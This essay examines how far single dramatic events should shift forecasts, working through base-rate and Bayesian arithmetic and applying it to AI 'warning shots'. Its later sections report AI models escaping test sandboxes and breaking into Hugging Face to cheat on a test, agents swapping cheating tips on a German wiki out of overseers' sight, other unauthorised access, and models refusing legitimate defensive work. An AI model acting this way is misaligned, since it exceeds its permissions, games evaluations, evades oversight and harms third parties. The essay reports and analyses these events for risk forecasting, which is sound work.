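# Scott Alexander's "Against Learning From Dramatic Events" and AI warning shots

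## What the essay argues

In "Against Learning From Dramatic Events", published in January 2024 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that a single shocking event should change people's beliefs very little if they had already estimated how often such events happen. A pandemic or a massacre adds one case to what they knew, which seldom changes a careful estimate much. Alexander still thinks dramatic events matter a great deal, because they allow people who already agreed with one another to act at the same time.

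### The lab-leak calculation

Alexander begins with the question of whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He thinks the answer should make little difference to whether governments permit dangerous research on viruses, though many people treat it as decisive. He illustrates his reasoning with invented but plausible numbers.

The calculation needs three terms. A base rate is how often a kind of event happens over a given period or among a given number of cases: lab-leak pandemics per decade, say. A prior is the probability, or spread of probabilities, that someone holds before new evidence arrives. An update is the change in a probability that new evidence justifies. Nobody knows the true base rate of lab-leak pandemics, so a sensible prior has to cover more than one guess about it. Alexander's imaginary reasoner has two. On the "common" theory, the chance of a lab-leak pandemic in any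 decade is 33%. On the "rare" theory it is 10%. Before COVID the reasoner gives each theory a probability of one half, so the forecast for a decade is the average of the two:

0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.215, or about 21%.

Now suppose investigators prove that COVID was a leak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, tells the reasoner to weight each theory by how strongly it predicted what happened, then rescale so that the weights add up to one. The new probability of the "common" theory is

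(0.5 × 0.33) / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.165 / 0.215 ≈ 0.77.

The "rare" theory keeps the remaining 0.23. The forecast for the next decade uses the new weights:

0.77 × 0.33 + 0.23 × 0.10 ≈ 0.277.

Alexander rounds the weights to 76 and 24 and arrives at 27.5%.

If the decade passes without a lab-leak pandemic, the same calculation uses the chances of *no* leak, which are 67% and 90%. The probability of the "common" theory falls to (0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.43, and the forecast falls to 0.43 × 0.33 + 0.57 × 0.10 ≈ 0.20. A proven leak therefore adds about six points to the forecast, while the absence of one removes one or two. The two changes should differ in size, because both theories made a decade without a leak the more likely outcome, so such a decade is only weak evidence between them.

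Confidence in the "common" theory rises a lot, from 50% to 77%. The forecast moves much less because it can't exceed 33%, the risk under the gloomier of the two theories Alexander chose for his example.

Alexander argues that someone who would ban dangerous virology at a 27.5% risk per decade would probably ban it at 20% too. The origin of COVID should change the decision only for someone whose threshold lies between those two figures, and few people have a threshold that precise.

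This argument assumes that we find out whether Covid came from a lab leak. While the evidence is still disputed, Alexander says in a footnote, the update should be smaller still, because anyone who thought leaks very unlikely should also doubt that this was one. Most people would believe an eyewitness who reported a yellow car but not one who reported a UFO. He adds that this reasoning is mathematically correct but easily goes wrong, because a person can use it to explain away every piece of bad news in turn.

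### Terrorism and the estimate made in advance

Alexander's second case is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Americans said at the time that 9/11 had changed everything, and the government built a new department on the theory that terrorism was now a giant threat. Alexander thinks the government should have done most of its work before the attack. Analysts could have counted small attacks every few years and large ones every decade or so, then fitted a power law, a curve on which events grow rarer at a steady rate as they grow larger. They would have expected an enormous attack every so often, say every fifty years (his figure, for the sake of argument). The government could then have asked whether, on the day of such an attack, it would wish it had spent more on prevention. If so, it could have spent the money beforehand. After the attack, he thinks, it should have checked that the estimate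 still held and kept the same budget.

Alexander argues against dismissing events as science fiction because they have not happened yet. Weapons that can kill thousands exist and terrorists can get them, so he thinks attacks with them have some frequency, which we should try to estimate. He estimates that terrorists will successfully detonate a nuclear weapon once every century or two. He would like to think that if it happened tomorrow, he would recommend the same precautions as he does today.

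Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did something close to estimating the chance of an attack as large as 9/11 without hindsight. They took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed 9/11, which left a largest event of about 500 deaths. They then resampled the remaining data thousands of times, fitted a curve to the deadlier attacks in each sample, and computed the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11. That chance was between 11% and 35% over the forty years, depending on the curve. Data from before 9/11 alone gave a similar rate. This is good support for Alexander's main point here, since an attack of that size was quite plausible given the other attacks.

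Alexander's details hold up less well. At a constant rate, 11–35% over forty years means one such attack somewhere in the world every 90 to 340 years, which is much rarer than one every fifty years. He also jokes that the right curve is always a power law, but Clauset and Woodard could not tell a power law from two rival curves, and the choice of curve accounts for most of the threefold spread in their answer. Worldwide, the yearly count of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, although Alexander writes that attacks continued after 9/11 at about the same rate as always. The share of attacks that killed ten or more people stayed near 8%, but more attacks mean a higher chance of a catastrophic one. For the decade from 2012, Clauset and Woodard put that chance at 4–12% if the world returned to about 400 deadly attacks a year,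 and at 19–46% if it stayed at about 2,000. A forecaster who ignored 9/11 would therefore still have had good reason to raise their estimate because of the increase in small attacks.

### Events with a long record

Alexander is harsher about drawing lessons from events that have already happened many times. By any definition there have been more than a hundred mass shootings, and after each one people treat the killer's politics or religion as proof of something. Anyone who cares about the question can count the past cases. Those cases are a reference class, the set from which a base rate is taken, and one more shooting barely changes it. He suggests checking again in five years. He applies the same rule to himself. If someone who shared all his views committed a mass shooting, he would be very sad but change none of his beliefs, though two in a row would be strange enough to make him reconsider.

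Alexander's example of sexual harassment depends on the size of the group. About 5% of people admit in surveys to having sexually harassed someone, and he supposes the true figure is 10% because people have every reason to lie. A community of 10,000 people would then contain about 1,000 harassers. Someone who reads a news story about one of them learns that there is at least one, but should already have expected about a thousand. A reader might object that a particular case was unusually bad, or that the community handled it badly. Alexander answers that among a thousand cases some will be very bad, and the community will bungle at least one. He also thinks salient stories mislead people. When he looked up which fields had the most harassment, retail was worst and science and engineering were among the best, the reverse of what people around him believed.

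He admits that his next case is defensive. Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with evidence and careful reasoning. The movement suffered two scandals in quick succession. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to the movement, turned out to have committed fraud. In 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. Critics drew lessons from each, and Alexander sets them side by side:

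| Lesson people drew from FTX | Lesson people drew from the OpenAI board affair |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive star executive early, even without proof | Do not accuse a star executive of deception without proof |
| A company needs a strong board | An overly strong board is dangerous |
| In a scandal, keep quiet until a lawyer says otherwise | Get your side of the story out at once |
| Forget clever strategy and do the plainly right thing | Play corporate politics well or lose |

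Learning the left-hand column thoroughly made people more likely to make the mistakes in the right-hand one. Good judgment about how many warning signs justify an accusation lies somewhere between the two, and Alexander thinks people acquire it by looking at many cases. If they instead update as hard as possible on the latest failure, they swing between opposite errors. He sees the same swing after 9/11, when a government that had failed to foresee one plot came to believe in a plot by Saddam Hussein that did not exist. bern (2024) copied this part of the essay in full in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

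### The exceptions he grants

Alexander then asks whether this can be right, given how much of politics consists of reacting to the news, and he grants five exceptions. First, people still need to respond to the event itself. New Orleans needs aid after a hurricane even if estimates of hurricane risk haven't changed. Second, old models need updating from time to time, and a dramatic event may remind people to add all the cases since the last revision. Third, an event can expose a flaw in a model. If investigators found that the Illuminati had organised a terrorist attack, having just switched to terrorism from manipulating markets, people should expect more attacks, because no earlier estimate allowed for the switch. Fourth, people should update a lot when something that seemed nearly impossible happens even once. Anyone who learns that King Charles is a lizardman should start to wonder about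 Joe Biden. Fifth, some events show how a particular person or thing works. Someone whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity learns something about the spouse that they couldn't have learned from base rates.

Alexander calls these counterarguments minor, but the last three matter more than that suggests, because most people who insist that an event changed everything are claiming one of them. Someone who believes that 9/11 introduced a new kind of terrorist, who wanted deaths where older groups had wanted concessions, is saying that the old model was flawed. Alexander gives clear examples of events that do and don't justify a major change of view, but no rule for the cases in between.

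### Why dramatic events still matter

The counterargument Alexander considers fundamental is about coordination. His example is #MeToo, the campaign against sexual abuse that took off in 2017 after women accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein. People in Hollywood already knew that abuse was widespread, and many knew about Weinstein. Alexander argues that insiders learned almost nothing from the accusations, but that the accusations created common knowledge, meaning that everyone now knew that everyone else knew.

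Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes it from mutual knowledge, where each person knows the fact but may know nothing about what the others know. For example, each student in a class may know that the teacher will be late but believe that nobody else does. Once one of them says so aloud, they all know that the others know too.

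A puzzle in the same entry shows that the difference can decide whether anyone acts. Suppose two people at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Everyone can see every face except their own, so everyone already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones clean up. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each of the two then reasons that if the other were the only messy one, that person would have seen only clean faces and reached for a napkin immediately. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. The diners already knew what the cook announced, but without the announcement the two would not have wiped their faces.

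Alexander also describes the Weinstein accusations as a Schelling point, an option that stands out as the natural choice for people who can't agree on one in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling, after whom the idea is named, asked students where they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. A campaign against powerful abusers has a similar problem with timing. Few people will join unless they expect it to win, since losing wastes their effort and exposes them to retaliation, and it will win only if many join. The accusations persuaded everyone that the time had come, and this belief came true because it led people to join.

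Alexander thinks the same mechanism operates after terrorist attacks and mass shootings, partly because of people he calls stupid, who believe a thing is possible only in the days after it happens. He advises activists to use such moments, a practice he calls a necessary evil, as long as they held the view all along and don't talk themselves into thinking the event proved it. *Against Recent Events*, a short post on the blog Bet On It, starts from much the same view of the evidence but rejects the tactic. Its author would rather fail to persuade than pretend that recent events show anything.

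### What "warning shot" means

People who worry about advanced AI call a dramatic event that might rouse the world in time a "warning shot". They also use the term in a stricter sense, given in the EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry, for a global catastrophe that makes people worry more about later ones and so indirectly lowers existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that a warning shot in this sense requires large-scale harm. An event that raises concern without such harm is then only a "warning sign", and one that creates common knowledge that it is time to act is a "fire alarm". The fire alarm is the closest of the three to what Alexander says about #MeToo.

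The loose sense covers any event short of the worst case that raises concern about a larger AI danger, harmful or not. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* describes both senses. Its example is an AI system that tries to take over a data centre but fails before doing significant damage, which is a warning shot only in the loose sense. The two senses also differ on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which AISafety.info calls a notable warning shot, although AI Impacts rates the harm it caused as too small to measure.

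More recent writing tends to use the term in the loose sense. A 2026 post, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, describes warning shots as events that "often" work by causing harm. It lists surprise among the things that make one effective, meaning that the audience must see something it had not thought plausible. Combined with Alexander's arithmetic, this implies that a warning shot changes the beliefs of people who had no forecast or a bad one. People who already had a good forecast benefit mainly because others come to agree with them.

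Alexander's essay does not discuss AI warning shots. Its only AI example is the OpenAI board affair, which he treats as a story about executives and boards. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, he wrote in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that he found it hard to understand the people who had changed their views because of the break-in.

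## How far one AI incident should move a forecast

Whether someone should have changed their mind after the Hugging Face break-in depends on what they expected beforehand, and how firmly. Alexander's essay implies a way to check this, though he never sets it out as a procedure. For an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts in a way that could have caused it, the steps would be:

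1. Before anything happens, describe the class of event and write down how often you expect it.
2. Take that rate from a reference class of past cases, and note how unsure of it you are.
3. When an event occurs, compute the new rate.
4. Check whether the new rate crosses a threshold at which you would decide differently.

Forecasters have to write down their forecasts before an event because afterwards almost anyone can claim to have expected it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked Alexander what number he had given, before FTX collapsed, for billion-dollar frauds per decade motivated by effective altruism. The essay doesn't give one. Another commenter warned that "my distribution already included this" can become an excuse for never learning anything.

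### Choosing the past cases

There is no formula for deciding which past events count as the same kind of thing, and the choice can change an estimate a lot. When Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law to all deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007, they put the chance of an attack as deadly as 9/11 at 30–35%. The estimate rose to 47.5% when they used only international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, and fell to 22.5% when they used only attacks in economically developed countries.

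These estimates conflict, because a huge international attack can't be more likely than a huge attack of any kind. International attacks make up only 12% of the records, but a larger share of them are very deadly, and pooling them with thousands of domestic attacks can hide this. Some of the gap may also be noise, since the 90% interval for international attacks runs from 31% to 61%. A careful forecaster would try several reference classes and treat the disagreement between them as part of the uncertainty.

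Short records can also mislead forecasters. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, the statistician White (2013) gives the example of assassinations of American presidents. There had been none by 1864, so a forecaster relying on history alone would have expected none in the next forty years. There were three. A forecaster looking back in 1902 would then have expected five in the twentieth century, and there was one. White admits that the example is hardly definitive, and the forecaster of 1864 could have avoided the mistake, because a record with no cases shows only that the rate is probably low, not that it is zero.

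White also points out that a risk of 11–35% over forty years sounds ominous but seems negligible when expressed as around 1 in 100,000 per day. The forecast should therefore cover a period that suits the decision.

### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that contributors and editors build from press reports, is the obvious source for a rate of AI incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a qualifying incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The database's editors don't define harm strictly, and a contributor needs only a plausible argument that some occurred. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, including Tesla crashes and deepfake scams, with between one and 58 reports each.

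By October 2025 it held 1,200, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. A count can rise because each use of AI carries more risk, because people use AI more, or because journalists report more of what goes wrong, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous.

Abraham and colleagues could check the database against better data in one area, self-driving cars in California. Companies testing there must report every collision within ten days, as well as the miles they drive. From 2019 to early 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is perfect). Over the years with mileage data, the database's raw count was roughly flat while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though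 that decline could easily be chance.

The team's proposed remedy comes from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. Instead of estimating an exact rate, they sort each type of incident into one of six phases:

- no recorded cases
- rare
- expanding rapidly without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated
- endemic but mitigated
- rare and mitigated

Abraham and colleagues first try to correct the incident counts for reporting delays, usage and press attention. This did not work well for cars. When they sorted the months into phases, once using the database and once using the state's collision reports, the two results agreed in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance. They conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input.

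There is no official record of deepfakes to compare with, so the team used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for use. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already jumped in March 2022, and it stayed high for 43 months. The later period qualified as "mitigated" under the six-phase rules, but the team used their judgment to override that label because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

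The phases are rough, but they help in judging how far an incident should move a forecast. The first few cases of a rare type of incident can change a forecast a lot, whereas one more deepfake fraud should barely change it because that type is already endemic.

### How the spread of the prior sets the update

Two people can hold the same forecast and need to update it by very different amounts after the same event. The lab-leak forecast moved little because its two theories gave fairly similar probabilities. Some readers tried other priors, and the table adds one more in its last row, for someone who thinks an event is almost impossible but isn't sure.

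| Possible rates per period, and their weights | Forecast before | Forecast after one event |
|---|---|---|
| 33% or 10%, equally likely | 21% | 27.5% |
| Any rate, with low ones likelier (weight proportional to (1 − rate)³) | 20% | 33% |
| 90% (weight 10%) or 10% (weight 90%) | 18% | 50% |
| 100% (weight 20%) or 0% (weight 80%) | 20% | 100% |
| 33% (weight 5%) or 0.1% (weight 95%) | 1.7% | 31% |

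In the last row, the forecast beforehand is 0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.017. After one event, the weight on the high rate becomes (0.05 × 0.33) / 0.01745 ≈ 0.95, and the forecast rises to about 0.95 × 0.33 ≈ 0.31. This is a numerical example of Alexander's exception for things that seemed nearly impossible. If the evidence supported giving the high rate only 5%, the person was right to do so, and is also right to revise the forecast this much after the event.

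In every row, if the event either happens or doesn't in each period, one occurrence raises the forecast by the variance of the prior divided by its mean. The mean is the forecast itself, and the variance is the average squared distance of the possible rates from it. In the lab-leak case, both rates lie 0.115 from the forecast of 0.215, so the rise is 0.115² / 0.215 ≈ 0.06, the six points that Alexander found. The rise is larger when the prior is wider and, for the same spread, when the forecast is lower.

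For events that can happen several times a year, statisticians often use the gamma-Poisson rule. It treats a prior as a record of some number of events over some number of years. Each new year adds that year's events to the event count and one to the year count. The forecast for events per year is the event count divided by the year count. The rule assumes that events occur independently at a steady rate.

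Suppose two forecasters both expect 0.2 events a year. One has a record of 20 events in 100 years. The other has a weak opinion, worth about as much as half an event in 2.5 years. If one event happens in the next year, the first forecaster moves to 21/101, or 0.21, and the second moves to 1.5/3.5, or 0.43, more than double the original forecast. Both updates are correct. If no event happens, the first stays at about 0.20 and the second drops to 0.14. Anyone who would raise their forecast sharply after an incident therefore also has to lower it substantially when nothing happens.

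Someone forecasting serious AI incidents looks much more like the second forecaster. People have been reporting incidents to the AI Incident Database only since 2019, and the systems change every few months, so an incident with an old model is weak evidence about a new one. Suppose a forecaster halves the weight of old evidence with each passing year. Then, however long the record gets, it can't be worth more than 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years of fresh evidence, and a single event will always move their forecast a lot.

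A forecaster of common incidents, such as deepfake scams or minor collisions, has plenty of recent cases and should barely change the forecast after one more. Alexander's advice suits these incidents well, but it is weakest for the rare, serious ones that people call warning shots.

### When a small update changes a decision

Alexander argued that few people would accept a 20% risk per decade but reject a 27.5% one. That is plausible for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to ban a field of research, but less so for someone comparing costs and benefits.

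Suppose a precaution costs 1 and halves the risk of a loss of 9. At a risk of 20% it saves 0.5 × 0.20 × 9 = 0.90 on average, which is less than it costs, but at 27.5% it saves 1.24 and is worth buying. The break-even risk is 1 / (0.5 × 9), or about 22%. An organisation with many possible precautions, all with different costs, may well find one or two whose break-even risk lies between the old forecast and the new one.

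If the loss were 90 instead of 9, the break-even risk would be 2.2%, and the precaution would have been worth taking all along. This is the situation Alexander has in mind. Even a large update, such as from 1.7% to 31%, should not change the decision if the precaution was already worth taking at 1%.

### Objections from Alexander's readers

Several of Alexander's readers objected that most people have no prior to update. Many had never heard of research that makes viruses more dangerous, so learning that it existed was big news whether or not COVID came from a laboratory. One reader thought he was unfair to call such people stupid, which is a reasonable objection because nobody has a considered forecast for every danger. The best reply is that people can still build a prior after the event from the cases recorded before it, as Clauset and Woodard did when they took 9/11 out of their data.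 They can then update on the event once. Someone who skips the first step is likely to count the event twice, first when guessing how common such events are and again when reacting to it.

Other readers pointed out that one event can cause another. The Columbine school shooting of 1999 gave later killers an example to copy, and sponsors who see a terrorist attack succeed may pay for more. Researchers already study this with self-exciting models, in which each event makes further ones more likely. White cites studies that apply them to airline hijackings, insurgent attacks in Iraq, and terrorism in Southeast Asia and Colombia.

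An event can also make similar ones less likely. Airliners now have locked cockpit doors, and passengers have learned not to cooperate with hijackers. The arithmetic above covers only what an event shows about the existing rate, so a forecaster has to estimate separately how the event changes the rate afterward. If copycats followed earlier events of the same kind, the forecast should already have allowed for them.

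One reader answered Alexander's joke about power laws with a link to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), whose methods Clauset and Woodard later used. Clauset and Woodard also fitted two curves whose tails eventually thin out faster than a power law's. The log-normal gave an 11% chance of a 9/11-sized attack over the forty years, and the stretched exponential gave 19%. It makes sense to fit several curves and report the range.

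A reader familiar with earthquakes raised a harder objection, that curves fitted to small earthquakes often fail for the biggest ones. A record-breaking earthquake is therefore much more informative than one extra case in a list of a million, because it shows what is physically possible. By the same reasoning, an AI incident far worse than any before it should change estimates of how bad incidents can get, even if it hardly changes the count of how many there have been.

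The objection that applies most directly to AI is that one incident can reveal that others may have gone undetected. A reader imagined a shop owner who believes, based on nightly stock checks, that the shop loses $200 a day to theft. The owner then notices a thief who has taken $500 of goods that the checks missed. This shows the owner that the checks don't work and that the true losses could be many times $200 a day.

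Alexander's harassment example mostly avoids this problem because he started from surveys, which include cases that never became public. AI incident databases rely on press reports rather than surveys. Ten known incidents imply about 11 in total if people notice 90% of all incidents, but 100 if they notice 10%. So when an incident comes to light by luck, the forecaster should reconsider how many others went unnoticed.

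### Forecasts that name the event in advance

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people to say beforehand which events would change their minds about AI. The main study is *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, August 2024). The researchers interviewed 24 people and turned their answers into 75 precise questions. Eight "superforecasters" (people with strong records of accurate prediction) and 11 experts worried about AI then considered a selection of these questions and estimated how each event would change the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Initially, the superforecasters put that probability at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at about 17%.

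| Event | Superforecasters multiply their forecast by | Experts multiply theirs by |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, moving freely or getting online | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2.4 | 1.4 |

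The sceptics' multipliers are larger, but their forecasts rise by fewer percentage points. Multiplying 0.25% by 13.4 gives about 3%, while multiplying 17% by 1.9 gives about 32%. A forecast that starts at 17% can't rise more than sixfold, because it can't exceed 100%. At least when measured by the multiplier, the pattern fits Alexander's view that people who already expected trouble have less to learn from it.

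The exact figures deserve little weight. McCaslin and colleagues note that one person's strong opinion was a big reason the first event ranked highest, and that for every question at least one person would have learned little or nothing. The starting forecasts were also unstable. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their extinction forecasts, perhaps because of the news or because the exercise made them think harder.

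The institute also brought together sceptics and people worried about AI risk to look for questions that would settle their disagreement. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the answer to one of the best questions they found for 2030 should close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The public can make the same kind of forecast in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on a forecasting website. Researchers can begin to check whether people change their minds as much as they said they would in 2030, when the earliest questions fall due.

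Later studies applied the method to biology, where answers come sooner. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025 by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most specialists expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model could already match top virologists on such a test. The specialists couldn't easily dismiss this result, because they had already said how much such abilities would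 raise the risk.

In an early 2026 follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a trial and recorded how they responded when it came in. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had the internet and language models from summer 2025, and the others had only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the first group and 12% of the second to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

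Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change seems right even though the forecasters had badly misjudged the trial, because such an outbreak depends on more than a novice's skill in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues also asked about a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the novices with models succeeded and only 5% of those without did, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%.

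## What observers concluded from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They wanted information that would help them cheat on the test, and they did no major damage. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its own models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reported that many people called the incident a warning shot. It was a warning shot only in the loose sense, because it caused no large-scale harm.

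### Why Alexander was not surprised

Alexander began *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten, with the mitigating facts. The model was taking a hacking test, which would naturally suggest hacking to it. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that it could do the work, and some experts thought the company had built the test environment badly. Hugging Face had used another AI to investigate, which one could call a win for AI in cybersecurity. People already knew that AI systems had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans, and the break-in followed from those two facts. Alexander still considered it a clear case of a misaligned AI going rogue, but he found nothing in it "conceptually new or surprising".

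Alexander could claim some credit for predicting the incident. *AI 2027*, a forecast he co-wrote in April 2025, argued that training models to complete tasks would give them goals based on success at those tasks. This predicted the mechanism but not how often it would lead to incidents, and he doesn't say in either of his July posts how likely he had thought it was that a model would break into a company by mid-2026. He comes closest in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, where he remarks that it had been "just barely" plausible that AI would never go rogue and try to hack people. Someone already that confident that it would happen learns almost nothing from the first case about whether it does.

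Sam Altman said in an interview that the Hugging Face incident was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander didn't understand this reaction, since Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have regarded such an event as "the most bog-standard possible expectation". He would have trusted Altman more if Altman had taken it calmly.

This seems a little unfair. An event can shake people without changing their forecast, as when a relative dies after a long illness. Altman could also learn from the incident how badly his own company's defences worked, which the literature couldn't have told him. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI noticed the problem on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut out the last of the intruders. This kind of lesson falls under Alexander's exception for events that show how a particular person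 or thing works.

### Insiders and outsiders

An OpenAI employee told Booth that from outside, the break-in felt like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Models had escaped from test environments before, and the company had patched the holes each time. The day before OpenAI admitted to the break-in, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model for escaping its sealed-off environment. Anthropic found out that a model had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park.

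The Weinstein case was similar. Employees who knew of several earlier escapes were learning of one more, while most outsiders hadn't known of any. In 2024, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that the Weinstein accusations were a huge and reasonable update for people outside Hollywood, because they learned something horrifying about the world. Similarly, someone who thought that AI models misbehaved only in staged experiments had good reason to change their mind in July. Alexander has followed the subject for years and is closer to the insiders, which may be part of why he found the people who updated so hard to understand.

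Insiders could also learn about scale from the incident. OpenAI said its review had found no other activity as severe or as large. An employee who had seen many small escapes could estimate how often they happened, but had little basis for estimating how large one could get.

### Incidents that stayed hidden

Alexander asked in July how many similar events the public had not heard about. One became public in September, when it emerged that OpenAI's agents had spent roughly two months using a little-used German programming wiki as a message board, where they exchanged tips on cheating in their tests. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.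 It described the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and noted that the industry has no standard for reporting such things. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two outside researchers had found some 15,000 edits by searching the open web.

Other cases became public around the same time. 80,000 Hours lists an attack that OpenAI agents made on the software service RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own tests.

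Those two reviews are valuable because they report how many runs the reviewers checked, but their rates of misbehaviour differ greatly, at about one run in 47,000 at Anthropic and one in 12 at the institute. The institute was running a hacking test and counted any unsanctioned action against a real target, including failed attempts. Averaging the two rates would therefore be misleading, and a forecaster first has to decide which kind of run and which kind of misbehaviour to forecast.

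Selective disclosure makes a base rate too low and distorts the timing of incidents. The wiki and RubyGems incidents happened before July, and Anthropic found its three cases by going back through old runs. Someone who dated incidents by their announcement would instead see a burst between mid-July and mid-September, as though the models had suddenly become much worse. A forecaster should use the date each incident occurred, and should expect the count to rise whenever people start looking.

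The public record probably misleads people about severity too. A company can easily keep quiet about an escape that hurts nobody outside, but not about one the victim reported to the police. Alexander raised the possibility that OpenAI had confessed only because law enforcement was already investigating. If incidents usually come to light this way, escapes are more common and typically milder than the record suggests. An outsider who learned about the wiki should therefore have raised their estimate of how often models escape, and perhaps slightly lowered their estimate of the average harm. They should also have put less trust in any company's assurance that it had found nothing else.

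### Is a harmless first case good news?

The economist Tyler Cowen thought people were updating in only one direction. In *The optimal Bayesian update?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he wrote that one reason to worry more was that the incident had come sooner and was more dramatic than expected. He also gave two reasons to worry less, which were that an inferior Chinese cyber-defence seemed to have worked fine and that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. He called the net effect "indeterminate".

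The point about Chinese defences comes from Hugging Face's account of its response. Its staff first asked leading American models for help, but the models refused because their safeguards misclassified the defensive work as an attack. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, shared commentary that the Chinese model had made a "heroic stand" and proved that open models can win battles.

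Alexander accepts the facts but calls this spin, and notes that Hugging Face's business benefits when open models become more prominent. He says the intruders got everything they wanted and left, and that the Chinese model then read the logs, explained some technical details and failed to identify the culprit.

Alexander's version also oversimplifies what happened. 80,000 Hours reports that most of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and that Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. Nothing suggests that the Chinese model stopped the attack. The incident does show that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse to look at an attack. An open model meets that need, but so would a closed one whose owner gave trusted defenders fuller access. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that a company can suspend an attacker's access to a closed model,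 but nobody can recall an open one.

Cowen's point about the lack of harm is more interesting. Alexander answered it with three analogies:

- A doctor finds early-stage cancer, and the patient's first symptom is a mild cough.
- Japan attacks Pearl Harbor as some had warned, and the first bomb hits an empty part of a battleship.
- A hurricane arrives as forecast, and its outermost cloud brings light rain.

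Nobody should relax in any of these cases, because cancers and hurricanes start weak and get stronger, and many more bombs follow the first in an air raid. The first observation shows that the danger is real, and people then judge how bad it will be from what they already know about that kind of danger.

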